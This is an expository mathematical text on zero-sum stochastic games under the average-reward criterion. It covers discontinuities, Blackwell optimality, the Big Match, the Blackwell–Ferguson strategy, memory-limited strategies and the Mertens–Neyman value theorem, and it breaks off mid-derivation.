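Fixing one of the four averages gives a payoff for every pair of strategies, so exact optimality and exact equilibrium have their usual meanings. The uniform criterion gives no such payoff, but it gives more information about games that eventually end. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) describes both traditions. Much of the early work fixed one average. For example, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson's 1968 solution of a game called the Big Match used the limit superior. The strategies in these early proofs also turned out to be ε-optimal in all sufficiently long games.

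### Two closed formulas

Recall the payoff formulas for a pair of stationary strategies with transition matrix P and expected stage payoffs r:

- discounted: λ(I − (1−λ)P)⁻¹r
- average: Qr

The discounted and average rewards are both weighted averages of the expected payoffs r, Pr, P²r, … at successive stages. Vrieze obtains the inverse of I − (1−λ)P by multiplying it by I + (1−λ)P + … + (1−λ)^N P^N. The middle terms cancel, leaving I − (1−λ)^(N+1) P^(N+1), which tends to I as N grows.

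The inverse exists for every λ > 0 and every P, and its entries are ratios of polynomials in the entries of P. The discounted payoff is therefore continuous in the players' action probabilities. *On the existence of discounted and average return equilibrium policies* (Federgruen, Vrieze and Wanrooy, 1975) proves the same continuity for games with infinitely many actions, if payoffs and transitions are continuous in the actions.

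We can also bound the change. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a change of strategy leaves r as it is but shifts at most a probability δ in each row of P. Let d be the largest resulting change in the discounted payoff from any state. The equation v = λr + (1−λ)Pv implies d ≤ (1−λ)(d + δ), so

d ≤ (1−λ)δ/λ.

The bound is 99δ at λ = 0.01 and 9,999δ at λ = 0.0001. For each λ, a small enough change in strategy has a small effect, but the bound grows without limit as λ falls to 0.

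### A jump in the average reward

The average reward can be discontinuous even with one player and two states. In state 1 the player earns 0 and chooses whether to stay or move to state 2, which is absorbing and pays 1 at every stage. A stationary strategy is specified by the probability ε of leaving state 1.

The average reward is 1 if ε > 0, because the player eventually leaves state 1, and 0 if ε = 0, because the player never leaves. The row of Q for state 1 is (0, 1) for every positive ε and (1, 0) at ε = 0. State 1 is transient for every positive ε but forms its own recurrent class at ε = 0.

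The discounted payoff u from state 1 satisfies u = (1−λ)[(1−ε)u + ε], which gives

u = (1−λ)ε/(λ + ε − λε).

For fixed λ, this is continuous in ε, including at ε = 0.

| Probability ε of leaving | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.908 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.497 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

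If λ falls to 0 first, the payoff tends to 1 for every positive ε, and it stays at 1 as ε then falls to 0. If ε falls to 0 first, the payoff tends to 0 for every positive λ, and it stays at 0 as λ then falls to 0. If both fall together with ε = cλ, the limit is c/(1+c), which can be any number between 0 and 1. At c = 1, for example, the player's expected wait is about as long as the discounting horizon, and the payoff tends to 1/2.

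Vrieze proves that if stationary strategies and their discounted payoffs both converge as λ falls to 0, the limiting payoff is always a mixture of the average rewards of the recurrent classes in the limiting chain. Here those rewards are 0 and 1, so the limiting payoff must lie between them. The weights in the mixture can differ from those that the limiting strategies themselves produce, which here put all the weight on 0.

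We can see where the convergence breaks down by writing the discounted matrix as

λ(I − (1−λ)P)⁻¹ = Q + λH, where H = Σ (1−λ)ⁿ(Pⁿ − Q), summed over n ≥ 0.

For a fixed P, H stays bounded as λ falls to 0, so the term λH vanishes, but H depends on P. In the example, the discounted payoff is roughly 1 − λ/ε when λ is much smaller than ε, so the correction is small only if the expected wait of 1/ε stages is short compared with 1/λ. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a single bound on H holds for all transition matrices in a closed set if every nonzero entry is at least some fixed δ > 0. Strategies whose action probabilities tend to zero violate this condition.

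Lee and Ryu (2026) prove in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* that the average reward is continuous as long as every action keeps a positive probability. The size of a positive probability doesn't affect which states are recurrent, so the average reward can jump only where some action's probability reaches zero.

The best strategy may be at that point. Suppose we swap the payoffs, so that state 1 pays 1 and state 2 pays 0. Staying forever now gives an average reward of 1, while leaving with any probability ε > 0 at each stage gives 0. A player who leaves by mistake with probability one in a million at each stage therefore gets the worst possible average reward. Under discounting with λ = 0.01, the same mistake would lower the discounted reward by only about 0.0001.

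### Where the discounted proof fails

Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, say that average-optimal strategies are difficult to compute because the operator is no longer a contraction and the payoff may be discontinuous in the strategies.

The rest game shows how the contraction is lost. If we set λ = 0 in Shapley's equations, the payoffs disappear. The equation for state 2 becomes v(2) = v(1), and all four entries of the matrix in state 1 equal v(1). The equations then hold whenever both states have the same value, even one larger than every payoff in the game. Keeping the payoffs and dropping only the discount, as in Sorin's operator Ψ, doesn't restore the contraction. Adding 5 to every continuation payoff raises every value by 5, so two lists of continuation payoffs that differ by 5 in every state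 still differ by 5 however many times we apply Ψ.

The average reward also doesn't depend on the rewards in any finite number of stages. Under discounting, two strategies that agree for the first t stages have payoffs that differ by at most (1−λ)^t times the range of the payoffs, so Shapley could cut the game off after t stages and then let t grow. In the one-player example, the discounted payoff from leaving at stage n is (1−λ)ⁿ, which falls to 0, the payoff from never leaving, as n grows. The average reward from leaving at stage n is 1 for every n, but never leaving gives 0.

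For the same reason, the average criterion doesn't distinguish between leaving at once and leaving with probability 0.1 per stage. Both give an average of 1, although the expected time in state 1 is one stage in the first case and ten in the second. Gaubert and colleagues study a series of stricter criteria that do. These compare the coefficients of the discounted payoff's expansion in powers of λ, one after another, starting with the average reward. In this example the expansion begins with 1 − λ/ε, so leaving at once (ε = 1) is best among the strategies with an average of 1.

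Finally, Shapley's proof works for any transition probabilities, but under the average criterion we need to know which states can lead to which others.

### Blackwell's theorem for one player

With one player and finitely many states and actions, an optimal strategy always exists despite these problems. By Blackwell's theorem, one pure stationary strategy is optimal for every λ up to some λ₀ > 0, and also for average reward. Game theorists now call such strategies Blackwell optimal. In the abstract of his 1962 paper, reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell said he treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one.

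The proof avoids the discontinuity because it compares finitely many strategies and holds each one fixed while λ falls to 0, so it needs no limit in ε.

How small λ₀ must be depends on the game. Let W be a positive whole number, and suppose staying in state 1 gives a reward of W−1 per stage, while leaving gives 0 now and W at every later stage. Staying forever is worth W−1 and leaving at once is worth (1−λ)W, so leaving is better exactly when λ < 1/W. If W is a million, a player with λ = 0.001 should still stay.

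Having many states can reduce λ₀ much further. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, cite examples with n states in which λ₀ is of the order of 2^(−n/3), or about one in a million for 60 states. They assume integer payoffs, and their own lower bounds on λ₀ depend on the number of states, the largest payoff and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. For two strategies that differ in only one state, they construct a polynomial whose sign shows which is better, and then bound its positive roots away from zero. Comparing such pairs is enough, because a strategy that can't be improved by a change in any single state is optimal under discounting. Earlier authors compared all pairs, which led to larger polynomials and weaker bounds.

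A Blackwell-optimal strategy need not be exactly optimal in a finite game. In one of Renault's examples, the player does best for all small λ by alternating between two states, earning 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. But if the player knows when the game ends, they can earn exactly 1 more in total by leaving this cycle three or four stages before the end. So no single strategy is optimal in all long finite versions of the game.

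### Why randomising matters

Blackwell's argument still works with two players if the game has perfect information, meaning that only one player has a real choice in each state. The matrix for each state then has a single row or a single column, so a pure action is optimal, and both players have pure stationary optimal strategies for every λ. Because there are finitely many pairs of such strategies, some pair is optimal for all small λ, and therefore also for the average reward. Dean Gillette tried to prove the average-reward result in 1957 but misapplied a theorem on limits of averages. Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman found the error and gave a correct proof in 1969. Federgruen and colleagues give a shorter proof similar to the argument above.

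When both players choose at once, they may need to randomise, and the best probabilities can change with λ. Because there are infinitely many mixed strategies, we can no longer conclude that one of them is optimal for infinitely many values of λ. We can still take a limit of the optimal strategies as λ falls to 0, but the strategies then change along with λ, and we have just seen that the limits may not commute.

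In Renault's game, the limit of player 1's discounted optimal strategies does badly under average reward. Player 1's optimal probability of B is close to √λ when λ is small. At λ = 0.0001, if player 2 keeps playing L, player 1 waits about 100 stages for the payoff of 1, which is short compared with 1/λ = 10,000. At λ = 0.000001, the wait is about 1,000 stages, compared with 1/λ = 1,000,000. The wait gets longer but takes up an ever smaller share of the time that matters, so the discounted value tends to 1. The optimal strategies, however, converge to always playing T, which gives player 1 an average reward of 0 if player 2 always plays L, and no strategy in the game has a worse guarantee.

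In Renault's game, the discounted and average values differ by about √λ, which implies that the players don't both have optimal stationary strategies for the average reward. To see why, suppose player 1 had such a strategy. Against it, player 2 faces a Markov decision process, whose discounted value differs from its average value by at most a constant times λ when λ is small. The discounted value of the game therefore couldn't fall short of the average value by more than that. Vrieze applies this argument to both players to show that the two values differ by at most a constant times λ whenever both have optimal stationary strategies. The difference in Renault's game exceeds this bound because √λ is far larger than any fixed multiple of λ once λ is small enough.

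Federgruen and colleagues point out that the same failure can occur with one player if there are infinitely many actions. Suppose that in a state paying 0 the player chooses any number ε from 0 to 1. With probability ε(1−ε) play moves to an absorbing state that pays 1, with probability ε² it moves to an absorbing state that pays 0, and otherwise it stays put. Repeating the same ε > 0 forever gives an average of 1−ε, and ε = 0 gives 0. The player can get as close to 1 as they like but can't reach it, because any positive ε carries some chance of ending up in the absorbing state that pays 0. With finitely many actions, there would be a smallest positive ε and hence a best choice. In a game, randomising between just two actions already gives a player a continuum of choices like this.

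In this example and in Renault's game, a small fixed probability is still nearly optimal. In the Big Match, player 1 can't get close to the value with any stationary strategy.

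## The Big Match: a game with no stationary equilibrium

Gillette published the Big Match in 1957. The players have a real choice in only one state:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 now and at every later stage | 0 now and at every later stage |
| **B** | 0, and the players choose again | 1, and the players choose again |

Player 1 can end the contest at any stage by playing T, and player 2's choice at that stage fixes the payoff forever. If player 1 plays B, the contest continues. Player 1 would like to play T against L, but risks playing it against R.

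In *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman describe the game as a variant of the ancient game of odd and even. Player 1 hides one or two pebbles, player 2 guesses the number, and player 1 wins the stage if the guess is wrong. The first time player 1 hides a single pebble, the result of that stage repeats forever. Hiding one pebble corresponds to T, and guessing two corresponds to L.

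Sources set up the Big Match differently, so it helps to check their conventions before comparing them. Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, exchanges the players' roles, so that player 2 can end the game. Flesch and colleagues swap the names of the rows. Hansen and his coauthors use payoffs of 1 and −1, so a value of 1/2 here is 0 in their work.

### Why stationary strategies fail

Player 2 can hold the expected payoff at every stage to 1/2, whatever player 1 does, by tossing a fair coin between L and R each time. While the contest is open, playing B gives an expected payoff of 1/2. Playing T ends the contest and fixes the payoff at 1 or 0 with equal probability.

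Player 1 has no stationary strategy that guarantees anything. Let q be the probability with which a stationary strategy plays T.

- If q > 0, player 2 always plays R. Sooner or later player 1 plays T against R, and the payoff is 0 forever after.
- If q = 0, player 2 always plays L. The contest never ends, and player 1 gets 0 at every stage.

The average reward is 0 in both cases, and no payoff in the game is lower.

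The game therefore has no stationary equilibrium. If a pair of stationary strategies gives player 1 an average of u, player 2 can lower this to 0, as we have just seen. Player 1 can get at least 1/2 by playing T immediately if player 2 chooses L at least half the time, and by always playing B otherwise. So player 2 can gain u by deviating, and player 1 can gain at least 1/2 − u. One of these gains is at least 1/4, so even an approximate stationary equilibrium is impossible if the permitted error is below 1/4. In Renault's game, by contrast, stationary strategies come arbitrarily close to optimal.

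Rogers traces the failure to a jump in the best replies. In the present orientation, player 2's best reply is to always play R for any positive q, however small, but to always play L if q is 0. Nash's method of proving that equilibria exist applies a fixed-point theorem to the players' best replies, and the theorem doesn't apply when these jump. As in the earlier one-player example, the jump occurs because the open state is transient for every positive q but recurrent at q = 0. If play left the absorbing states with some small probability, the game would be unichain and this obstacle would disappear.

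### Knowing the stage number doesn't help

A Markov strategy can vary the probability of T from stage to stage. This was enough for an optimal strategy in the second game from Flesch and colleagues, but they show with a short argument that it doesn't help in the Big Match.

Under a Markov strategy, the chance that player 1 first plays T at a given stage, ending the contest, doesn't depend on what player 2 does. These chances add up to at most 1 over all stages, so the chance that the first T comes after stage N shrinks to zero as N grows. Player 2 chooses N large enough to make this chance less than ε, plays R up to stage N, and plays L from then on. The payoff is 0 forever once player 1 plays T by stage N, and 0 at every stage after N if player 1 never plays T. Player 1's long-run average is therefore positive only if the first T comes after stage N, so its expected value is below ε.

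Suppose, for example, that player 1 plays T with probability 1/(n+1)² at stage n. The chance that the contest never ends is then 1/2, and the chance that it ends after stage N is 1/(2(N+1)). Player 2 holds the average reward to 0.01 by playing R for 49 stages and L after that.

This reply works because player 2 changes from R to L. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) show in *Playing against a stationary opponent* that the game is much easier for player 1 if player 2 must use the same probabilities at every stage. Player 1 can then toss a fair coin once to choose between playing T at once and playing B forever. If player 2 plays L with probability y, T gives an expected payoff of y per stage and B gives 1−y, so the coin toss gives exactly 1/2 on average.

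Even this simplification fails if we add a third column that pays 1/2 and keeps the contest open whatever player 1 does. Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that no Markov strategy then comes close to 1/2 against every stationary opponent when λ is small. Player 1 can succeed by tossing a fair coin before each stage, playing T as long as it lands heads, and playing B forever after the first tails. A Markov strategy can't do this, because it randomises independently at each stage, so its choice can't depend on whether the coin has already landed tails.

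### The discounted game

Shapley's theorem guarantees stationary optimal strategies for every λ > 0. Let v be the discounted value of the open state. The matrix in Shapley's equation is

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | (1−λ)v | λ + (1−λ)v |

We can guess that v = 1/2 and check it. The bottom row becomes (1−λ)/2 and (1+λ)/2. If player 1 plays T with probability q, the two columns give the same payoff when

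q + (1−q)(1−λ)/2 = (1−q)(1+λ)/2,

which simplifies to q = λ(1−q), or

q = λ/(1+λ).

Both columns then give 1/2. If player 2 chooses each column half the time, both rows also give 1/2. So 1/2 solves the equation, and since the equation has only one solution, the value is 1/2 for every λ.

This strategy works because, on average, half the discounted weight falls on the stages before player 1 first plays T, and half on that stage and the ones after it. If player 2 always plays L, player 1 gets 0 before first playing T and 1 from then on. These payoffs are reversed if player 2 always plays R.

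| λ | Probability of T | Average wait for T, in stages | Guaranteed discounted payoff | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0909 | 11 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,001 | 1/2 | 0 |

As λ falls to 0, the values stay at 1/2 while player 1's optimal strategies converge to "always B", which guarantees an average reward of only 0. The optimal strategies for small positive λ also guarantee only 0, whereas in Renault's game they did well under average reward and only their limit was bad. The average wait for T is always one stage longer than the discounting horizon of 1/λ, so the wait takes up half the discounted weight however patient the players are. Under the average criterion, any finite wait has no weight, so player 2 loses nothing by playing R until player 1 plays T.

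An existence proof for average reward has to overcome this problem. We can't simply take optimal strategies for smaller and smaller λ and pass to the limit, even in a game whose discounted value doesn't change with λ. Vrieze's bound on the difference between the discounted and average values is therefore necessary for optimal stationary strategies to exist, but not sufficient. In the Big Match the difference is zero, as we will confirm with the next strategy, but player 1 still has no optimal stationary strategy.

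Finite games have the same problem. According to Hansen and colleagues, player 1 guarantees an average of exactly 1/2 in a game of known length by playing T with probability 1/(k+1) when k stages remain, counting the current one. This probability is 1/2 at the last stage and 1/101 at the first stage of a 100-stage game. The strategy doesn't use past actions, but player 1 has to know when the game ends. As the game gets longer, the probability of T at any fixed stage tends to zero, so the strategy again approaches "always B".

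### The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy

Markov strategies guarantee player 1 only 0, but player 1 can do better by letting the chance of T depend on player 2's past actions. Against a Markov strategy, player 2 can work out when T has become unlikely and then play L safely. If player 1 instead becomes more likely to play T whenever player 2 plays L, there is no such safe time. Hansen and colleagues describe a tempting argument that history shouldn't matter. Past payoffs are sunk costs, so the best plan from now on shouldn't depend on the past, and a Markov strategy should do as well as any other. This argument fails because it ignores how player 2 responds to the plan as a whole.

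Blackwell and Ferguson found a strategy of this kind in 1968, eleven years after Gillette's paper. Let m be the number of times player 2 has played R minus the number of times player 2 has played L, and let M be a large fixed integer. While the contest is open, player 1 plays T with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

When M = 49, player 1 starts by playing T with probability 1/2,500. This probability rises to 1/100 if player 2 has played L 40 more times than R, and to 1 if the excess reaches 49. When player 2 has mostly played R, player 1 has been earning 1s and has little reason to risk playing T, so the probability of T is small.

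Renault gives a full proof that this strategy guarantees almost 1/2. Renault first assigns the contest a score, which is 1/2 while the contest is open, 1 once player 1 has played T against L, and 0 once player 1 has played T against R. The proof then shows that for every M, the expected score after any number of stages is at least M/(2(M+1)), which is 0.49 for M = 49.

We only need to check fixed sequences of L and R. While the contest is open, player 1 has played nothing but B, so player 2 has nothing to react to. The proof is by induction on the number of stages. At the first stage, player 1 plays T with probability 1/(M+1)². If player 2 plays L and the contest stays open, m falls by 1, and player 1 continues as if the strategy had started with M−1. By the induction hypothesis, the expected score is at least

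1/(M+1)² + [1 − 1/(M+1)²] · (M−1)/(2M) = M/(2(M+1)).

If player 2 plays R, player 1 continues as if the strategy had started with M+1, and the expected score is at least

[1 − 1/(M+1)²] · (M+1)/(2(M+2)) = M/(2(M+1)).

The probability of T is chosen so that both columns lead to the same bound, just as it was in the discounted game.

The second step connects the score to the actual payoffs. Player 1 is certain to play T when m = −M, so the contest can't stay open after player 2 has played L more than M times more often than R. Over the first n stages of an open contest, player 1 has therefore received an average of at least 1/2 − M/(2n). Combining the two steps, player 1's expected average over n stages is at least

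M/(2(M+1)) − M/(2n),

whatever player 2 does. With M = 49, this is at least 0.48 in every game of 2,450 stages or more. A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2, but the game has to be longer before it takes effect. Because player 2 can hold the payoff to 1/2, the uniform value of the Big Match is 1/2. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy is also nearly optimal for the long-run average.

It is instructive to try some replies at M = 49.

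- If player 2 always plays L, player 1 plays T by stage 50 at the latest and gets 1 forever.
- If player 2 always plays R, the probabilities of T shrink so quickly that with probability 0.98 player 1 never plays it. The average reward is then 1, so player 1 expects 0.98.
- If player 2 alternates between L and R, starting with L, player 1 eventually plays T. The probability that it meets L is exactly 0.49, so this reply holds player 1 to the guaranteed amount.
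- The reply that defeats Markov strategies also fails. After 1,000 stages of R, player 2 can play L for at most 1,049 stages before player 1 is certain to play T. By then player 1 has averaged about 0.49, and T against L pays 1 from then on.

### Why 1/2 is out of reach

No strategy guarantees player 1 an average of exactly 1/2. As in Renault's game, player 2 can play L until the first stage at which player 1's strategy gives T some probability p > 0, and play R at that stage. Here player 2 also chooses between L and R by a fair coin toss at every later stage, which holds player 1 to 1/2 if T was not played. Player 1's expected average is then (1−p)/2, or 0 if T never gets a positive probability.

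So the Big Match has no exact equilibrium in strategies of any kind under average reward, but it does have approximate ones. If player 1 uses the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy and player 2 tosses a fair coin, player 1 can't gain by deviating, and player 2 can gain at most 1/(2(M+1)). Mertens and Neyman later proved that every finite zero-sum game has a value in this approximate sense.

### How much player 1 has to remember

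Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy depends on the history only through the number m. But m can take any of 2n−1 values during the first n stages, so the memory player 1 needs grows without limit.

To measure memory, Hansen and colleagues consider strategies in which player 1 is always in one of several memory states. The action probabilities depend on this state, and possibly on a clock that shows the stage number. After each stage, player 1 updates the memory state, possibly at random. A stationary strategy has one memory state and no clock, and a Markov strategy adds a clock. Strategies with finitely many memory states were known to be worthless if they had no clock or if player 1 updated the states without randomising. A long-standing open problem was whether a strategy with a clock and finitely many randomly updated states could work.

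They proved that a clock and two memory states are enough to get within any ε > 0 of the value. Their strategy divides the game into blocks of stages whose lengths eventually grow slowly. We can call the two memory states "armed" and "disarmed". Player 1 starts each block armed. While armed, player 1 plays T with a probability that rises during the block, from almost 0 at the first stage to almost 1 at the last if the block is long. Each time player 2 plays R, player 1 becomes disarmed with probability 1 − (1−ε)², which is about 2ε. Once disarmed, player 1 plays only B until the next block.

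Random disarming replaces counting. In a block of s stages, let m be the number of R's minus the number of L's since the block began. The probability that player 1 plays T for the first time at a given stage of the block works out to

ε(1−ε)^(s−1+m).

So even though player 1 never knows m, T again becomes more likely as player 2 plays more L's. It becomes less likely as player 2 plays more R's, because player 1 has then probably been disarmed.

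The construction uses less memory than the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy but takes far longer to start working. The proof requires player 1 to play only B until the blocks are late enough for a certain infinite sum to fall below ε, which takes about 10²³ stages at ε = 0.1. Player 2 can play L throughout that time, so the guarantee only applies to games much longer than that. The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy works within thousands of stages.

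The two memory states also have to be private. If player 2 could see that player 1 was disarmed, L would be safe for the rest of the block. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, prove that if player 2 can see the memory state, no finite number of states guarantees player 1 more than 0, even with a clock. They also show that player 1 can get close to the value with public memory if the number of states can grow. With probability close to 1, the number used in the first n stages grows only like log n. This strategy needs no clock, and the result holds for every finite zero-sum stochastic game.

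| Memory states | Clock | Can player 1 get close to 1/2? |
|---|---|---|
| One (stationary) | No | No |
| One (Markov) | Yes | No |
| Any finite number | No | No |
| Any finite number, updated without randomness | Yes | No |
| Any finite number, visible to player 2 | Yes | No |
| Two, private and randomly updated | Yes | Yes |
| Of the order of log n by stage n, visible but randomly updated | No | Yes |
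| 2n−1 by stage n (Blackwell–Ferguson) | No | Yes |

Randomness matters in the second-to-last row because, without a clock or random updating, the number of memory states must grow at least in proportion to n.

Hansen and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Yehuda Levy that a player who learns the opponent's actions only after a delay can still get close to the value, even if the delay at stage n grows like n/(log n)². But if the delay grows faster than n/log log n, player 1 can again guarantee only 0 in the Big Match.

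### Other ways to average

The value of 1/2 depends on averaging from the first stage onward. In *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, Neyman (2026) considers a wider class of averages, which only have to stay the same when all payoffs shift by one stage. Some of these averages put all their weight on longer and longer windows of stages that together make up a vanishing share of the game.

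Against the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy, player 2 can play L inside such windows and R everywhere else. Because there are far more R's than L's, m keeps growing and player 1 probably never plays T. The payoff is then 0 inside the windows, which are the only stages the average counts. Neyman constructs one fixed average of this kind under which player 2 has such a reply to every strategy. Under that average, player 1 can't guarantee more than 0 and player 2 still can't guarantee holding player 1 below 1/2, so the Big Match has no value.

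This can't happen when both players have stationary strategies that are optimal for the ordinary long-run average. Neyman shows that those strategies remain optimal, and the value remains the same, under every average in the class.

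## Why every finite zero-sum game still has an average-reward value

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy solves a single game. In 1974, Elon Kohlberg proved that every absorbing game, a game with only one non-absorbing state, has a value under the average criterion. Others had already proved this for games with perfect information and for irreducible games, in which play can get from every state to every other under any pair of stationary strategies. In *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (1976), Truman Bewley and Kohlberg proved that the discounted values converge as λ falls to 0 and that the values of finite-length games converge to the same limit as the length grows. In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every finite game has a value by finding strategies that guarantee this limit up to any ε > 0, even if the players don't know how long the game will last.

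### Optimality as a list of polynomial inequalities

Suppose we are given a discount weight λ, a number w(s) for every state, and mixed actions x and y for the two players in every state. By Shapley's theorem, w is the discounted value and x and y are optimal if, in every state s,

- for every action b of player 2, Σ x(a)[λ r(s,a,b) + (1−λ) Σ p(s'|s,a,b) w(s')] ≥ w(s), and
- for every action a of player 1, Σ y(b)[λ r(s,a,b) + (1−λ) Σ p(s'|s,a,b) w(s')] ≤ w(s).

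We also need the probabilities to be nonnegative and sum to 1. All of these conditions are polynomial in λ, x, y and w, and there are finitely many of them.

Neyman's *Real Algebraic Tools in Stochastic Games* explains why this is enough to control the values near λ = 0. A set is semialgebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe it. By the Tarski-Seidenberg theorem, such a set stays semialgebraic if we drop some of its coordinates. Dropping the strategies and all but one of the values leaves the graph of v_λ(s) as a function of λ. This graph is therefore semialgebraic, so v_λ(s) is a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are polynomials in λ. Near λ = 0, each root of such a polynomial is a power series in λ^(1/M) for some whole number M. Sufficiently close to 0, these roots don't cross and v_λ(s) is continuous, so it must equal the same root throughout that range.

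For all λ below some λ₀, therefore,

v_λ(s) = c₀(s) + c₁(s)λ^(1/M) + c₂(s)λ^(2/M) + …

The series has no negative powers of λ, because the values can't exceed the largest payoff. As λ falls to 0, every term except the first vanishes, so v_λ(s) converges to c₀(s), which we call v(s).

### Where the square root comes from

In Renault's game we can do the elimination by hand. Recall that T against L pays 0 and play continues, while T against R and B against L pay 1 forever and B against R pays 0 forever. Let x be the probability of T, y the probability of L and w the value. The inequalities are

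- x(1−λ)w + (1−x) ≥ w and x ≥ w for player 1,
- y(1−λ)w + (1−y) ≤ w and y ≤ w for player 2.

The first inequality becomes harder to satisfy as x grows, so player 1 can satisfy both only if x = w satisfies the first. This gives (1−λ)w² − 2w + 1 ≥ 0. The same argument for player 2 gives the opposite inequality. The strategies have now disappeared, and we are left with

(1−λ)w² − 2w + 1 = 0.

Its roots are 1/(1+√λ) and 1/(1−√λ). The second is larger than 1, so we get the same value as before:

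v_λ = 1/(1+√λ) = 1 − √λ + λ − λ^(3/2) + …

Here M is 2, and the limit is 1.

The square root comes from balancing two losses. Suppose player 1 plays B with probability q at every stage. If player 2 always plays R, player 1 loses q, the chance that B meets R at the first stage. If player 2 always plays L, player 1 loses about λ/q while waiting for B to come up, when λ is much smaller than q. The two losses are equal when q is about √λ, and each is then about √λ.

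Under the average criterion, waiting does not reduce the payoff, so the only loss is q. A stationary strategy with a small q is therefore nearly optimal but, as we saw earlier, no strategy guarantees exactly 1.

### The same limit for long finite games

Let v_n be the value per stage of the n-stage game, and let w_n be the discounted value at λ = 1/n. Renault gives a short argument, which he attributes to Neyman, that the two have the same limit. With Sorin's operator Ψ, which leaves out the discount, we can write

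v_(n+1) = Ψ(n v_n)/(n+1) and w_(n+1) = Ψ(n w_(n+1))/(n+1).

Applying Ψ to two lists never increases the largest difference between them. Let e_n be the largest difference between v_n and w_n in any state, and let δ_n be the largest difference between w_n and w_(n+1). Then

(n+1)e_(n+1) ≤ n e_n + n δ_n.

Since v_1 = w_1, adding up these inequalities gives

e_(m+1) ≤ (δ_1 + 2δ_2 + … + mδ_m)/(m+1).

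The right-hand side tends to zero if the sum of all the δ_n is finite. Convergence of the discounted values isn't enough, since they could converge while oscillating so much that their total movement is infinite. The series for v_λ rules this out because it implies that v_λ changes at a rate of at most Cλ^(1/M − 1) for some constant C. This rate may be infinite at λ = 0, but the total change between 0 and λ is at most CMλ^(1/M).

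In Renault's game, the two kinds of value are already close for moderate n.

| n | Discounted value at λ = 1/n | Value per stage of the n-stage game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.749 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The n-stage values v_n can't always be expanded in a series of fractional powers of n. Renault cites an example of Bewley and Kohlberg in which v_n behaves like (ln n)/n, and such a series has no logarithmic terms. In a companion paper, *The Asymptotic Solution of a Recursion Equation Occurring in Stochastic Games*, Bewley and Kohlberg show that a series in fractional powers of n does approximate the total value of the n-stage game up to log n.

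### The theorem of Mertens and Neyman

These results assume that players know λ or n and can choose their strategies accordingly. This knowledge makes a large difference in the Big Match. The game's value is 1/2 for every λ and n, but the strategies that are optimal for a known λ guarantee an average reward of only 0.

Mertens and Neyman published their full proof in 1981. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, state the theorem as follows. For every finite zero-sum game and every ε > 0, there are a strategy for each player and a number N such that, from every starting state s,

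- player 1's expected average over n stages is at least v(s) − ε for every n ≥ N, whatever player 2 does, and player 2's strategy keeps it to at most v(s) + ε in the same way;
- player 1's strategy also guarantees at least v(s) − ε for the expected limit inferior of the running average, and player 2's strategy keeps the expected limit superior to at most v(s) + ε.

The first part means that v is the uniform value. The second part implies that the game has the same value under all four versions of the long-run average, because player 1's guarantee holds for the smallest of the four and player 2's holds for the largest.

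C. Monash independently announced a weaker result in 1979, in which the number of stages needed, N, could depend on player 2's strategy. In the stronger theorem, the same N works for all of player 2's strategies, so player 2 can't gain by waiting until after stage N to change behaviour.

### A discount weight that depends on past payoffs

Player 1's strategy uses Shapley's optimal strategies but keeps changing the discount weight. Renault presents a version in which all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Player 1 keeps a score d_t and converts it into a discount weight λ_t, with higher scores giving smaller weights. At each stage, player 1 plays the optimal mix of the λ_t-discounted game for the current state. After receiving the payoff r_t and seeing the next state s_(t+1), player 1 sets

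d_(t+1) = max{d_1, d_t + r_t − v_(λ_t)(s_(t+1)) + 4ε}.

If the payoff was higher than the value of the new state, the score rises and player 1 becomes more patient. If it was much lower, the score falls and player 1 cares more about immediate payoffs. The score never falls below its starting level d_1, so λ_t never exceeds λ_1. The small bonus of 4ε pushes the score upward over time.

In the Big Match, this is close to the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy. The value of the open state is always 1/2, and Renault's construction allows the rule λ = 1/d². Player 1's optimal probability of playing T is then λ/(1+λ) = 1/(1+d²). While the contest is open, the score d rises by 1/2 + 4ε when player 2 plays R and falls by 1/2 − 4ε when player 2 plays L, unless it is at its floor. So player 1 again plays T with probability roughly one over the square of a count of R's minus L's.

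### Why the strategy works

We first compare payoffs with the values of the states. By the update rule, whenever the score is above its floor,

r_t = v_(λ_t)(s_(t+1)) + (d_(t+1) − d_t) − 4ε.

When the floor applies, the payoff may be lower than this by at most 1. If we add up these equations over n stages, the changes in the score sum to d_(n+1) − d_1, which is never negative. Player 1's average payoff is therefore at least the average value of the states visited, minus 4ε and minus the fraction of stages that end with the score at its floor. We still need to show that the states keep their value on average and that the score is rarely at its floor.

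Because player 1 plays optimally for λ_t, Shapley's inequality holds at every stage:

E[λ_t r_t + (1−λ_t)v_(λ_t)(s_(t+1))] ≥ v_(λ_t)(s_t).

Rearranging it gives

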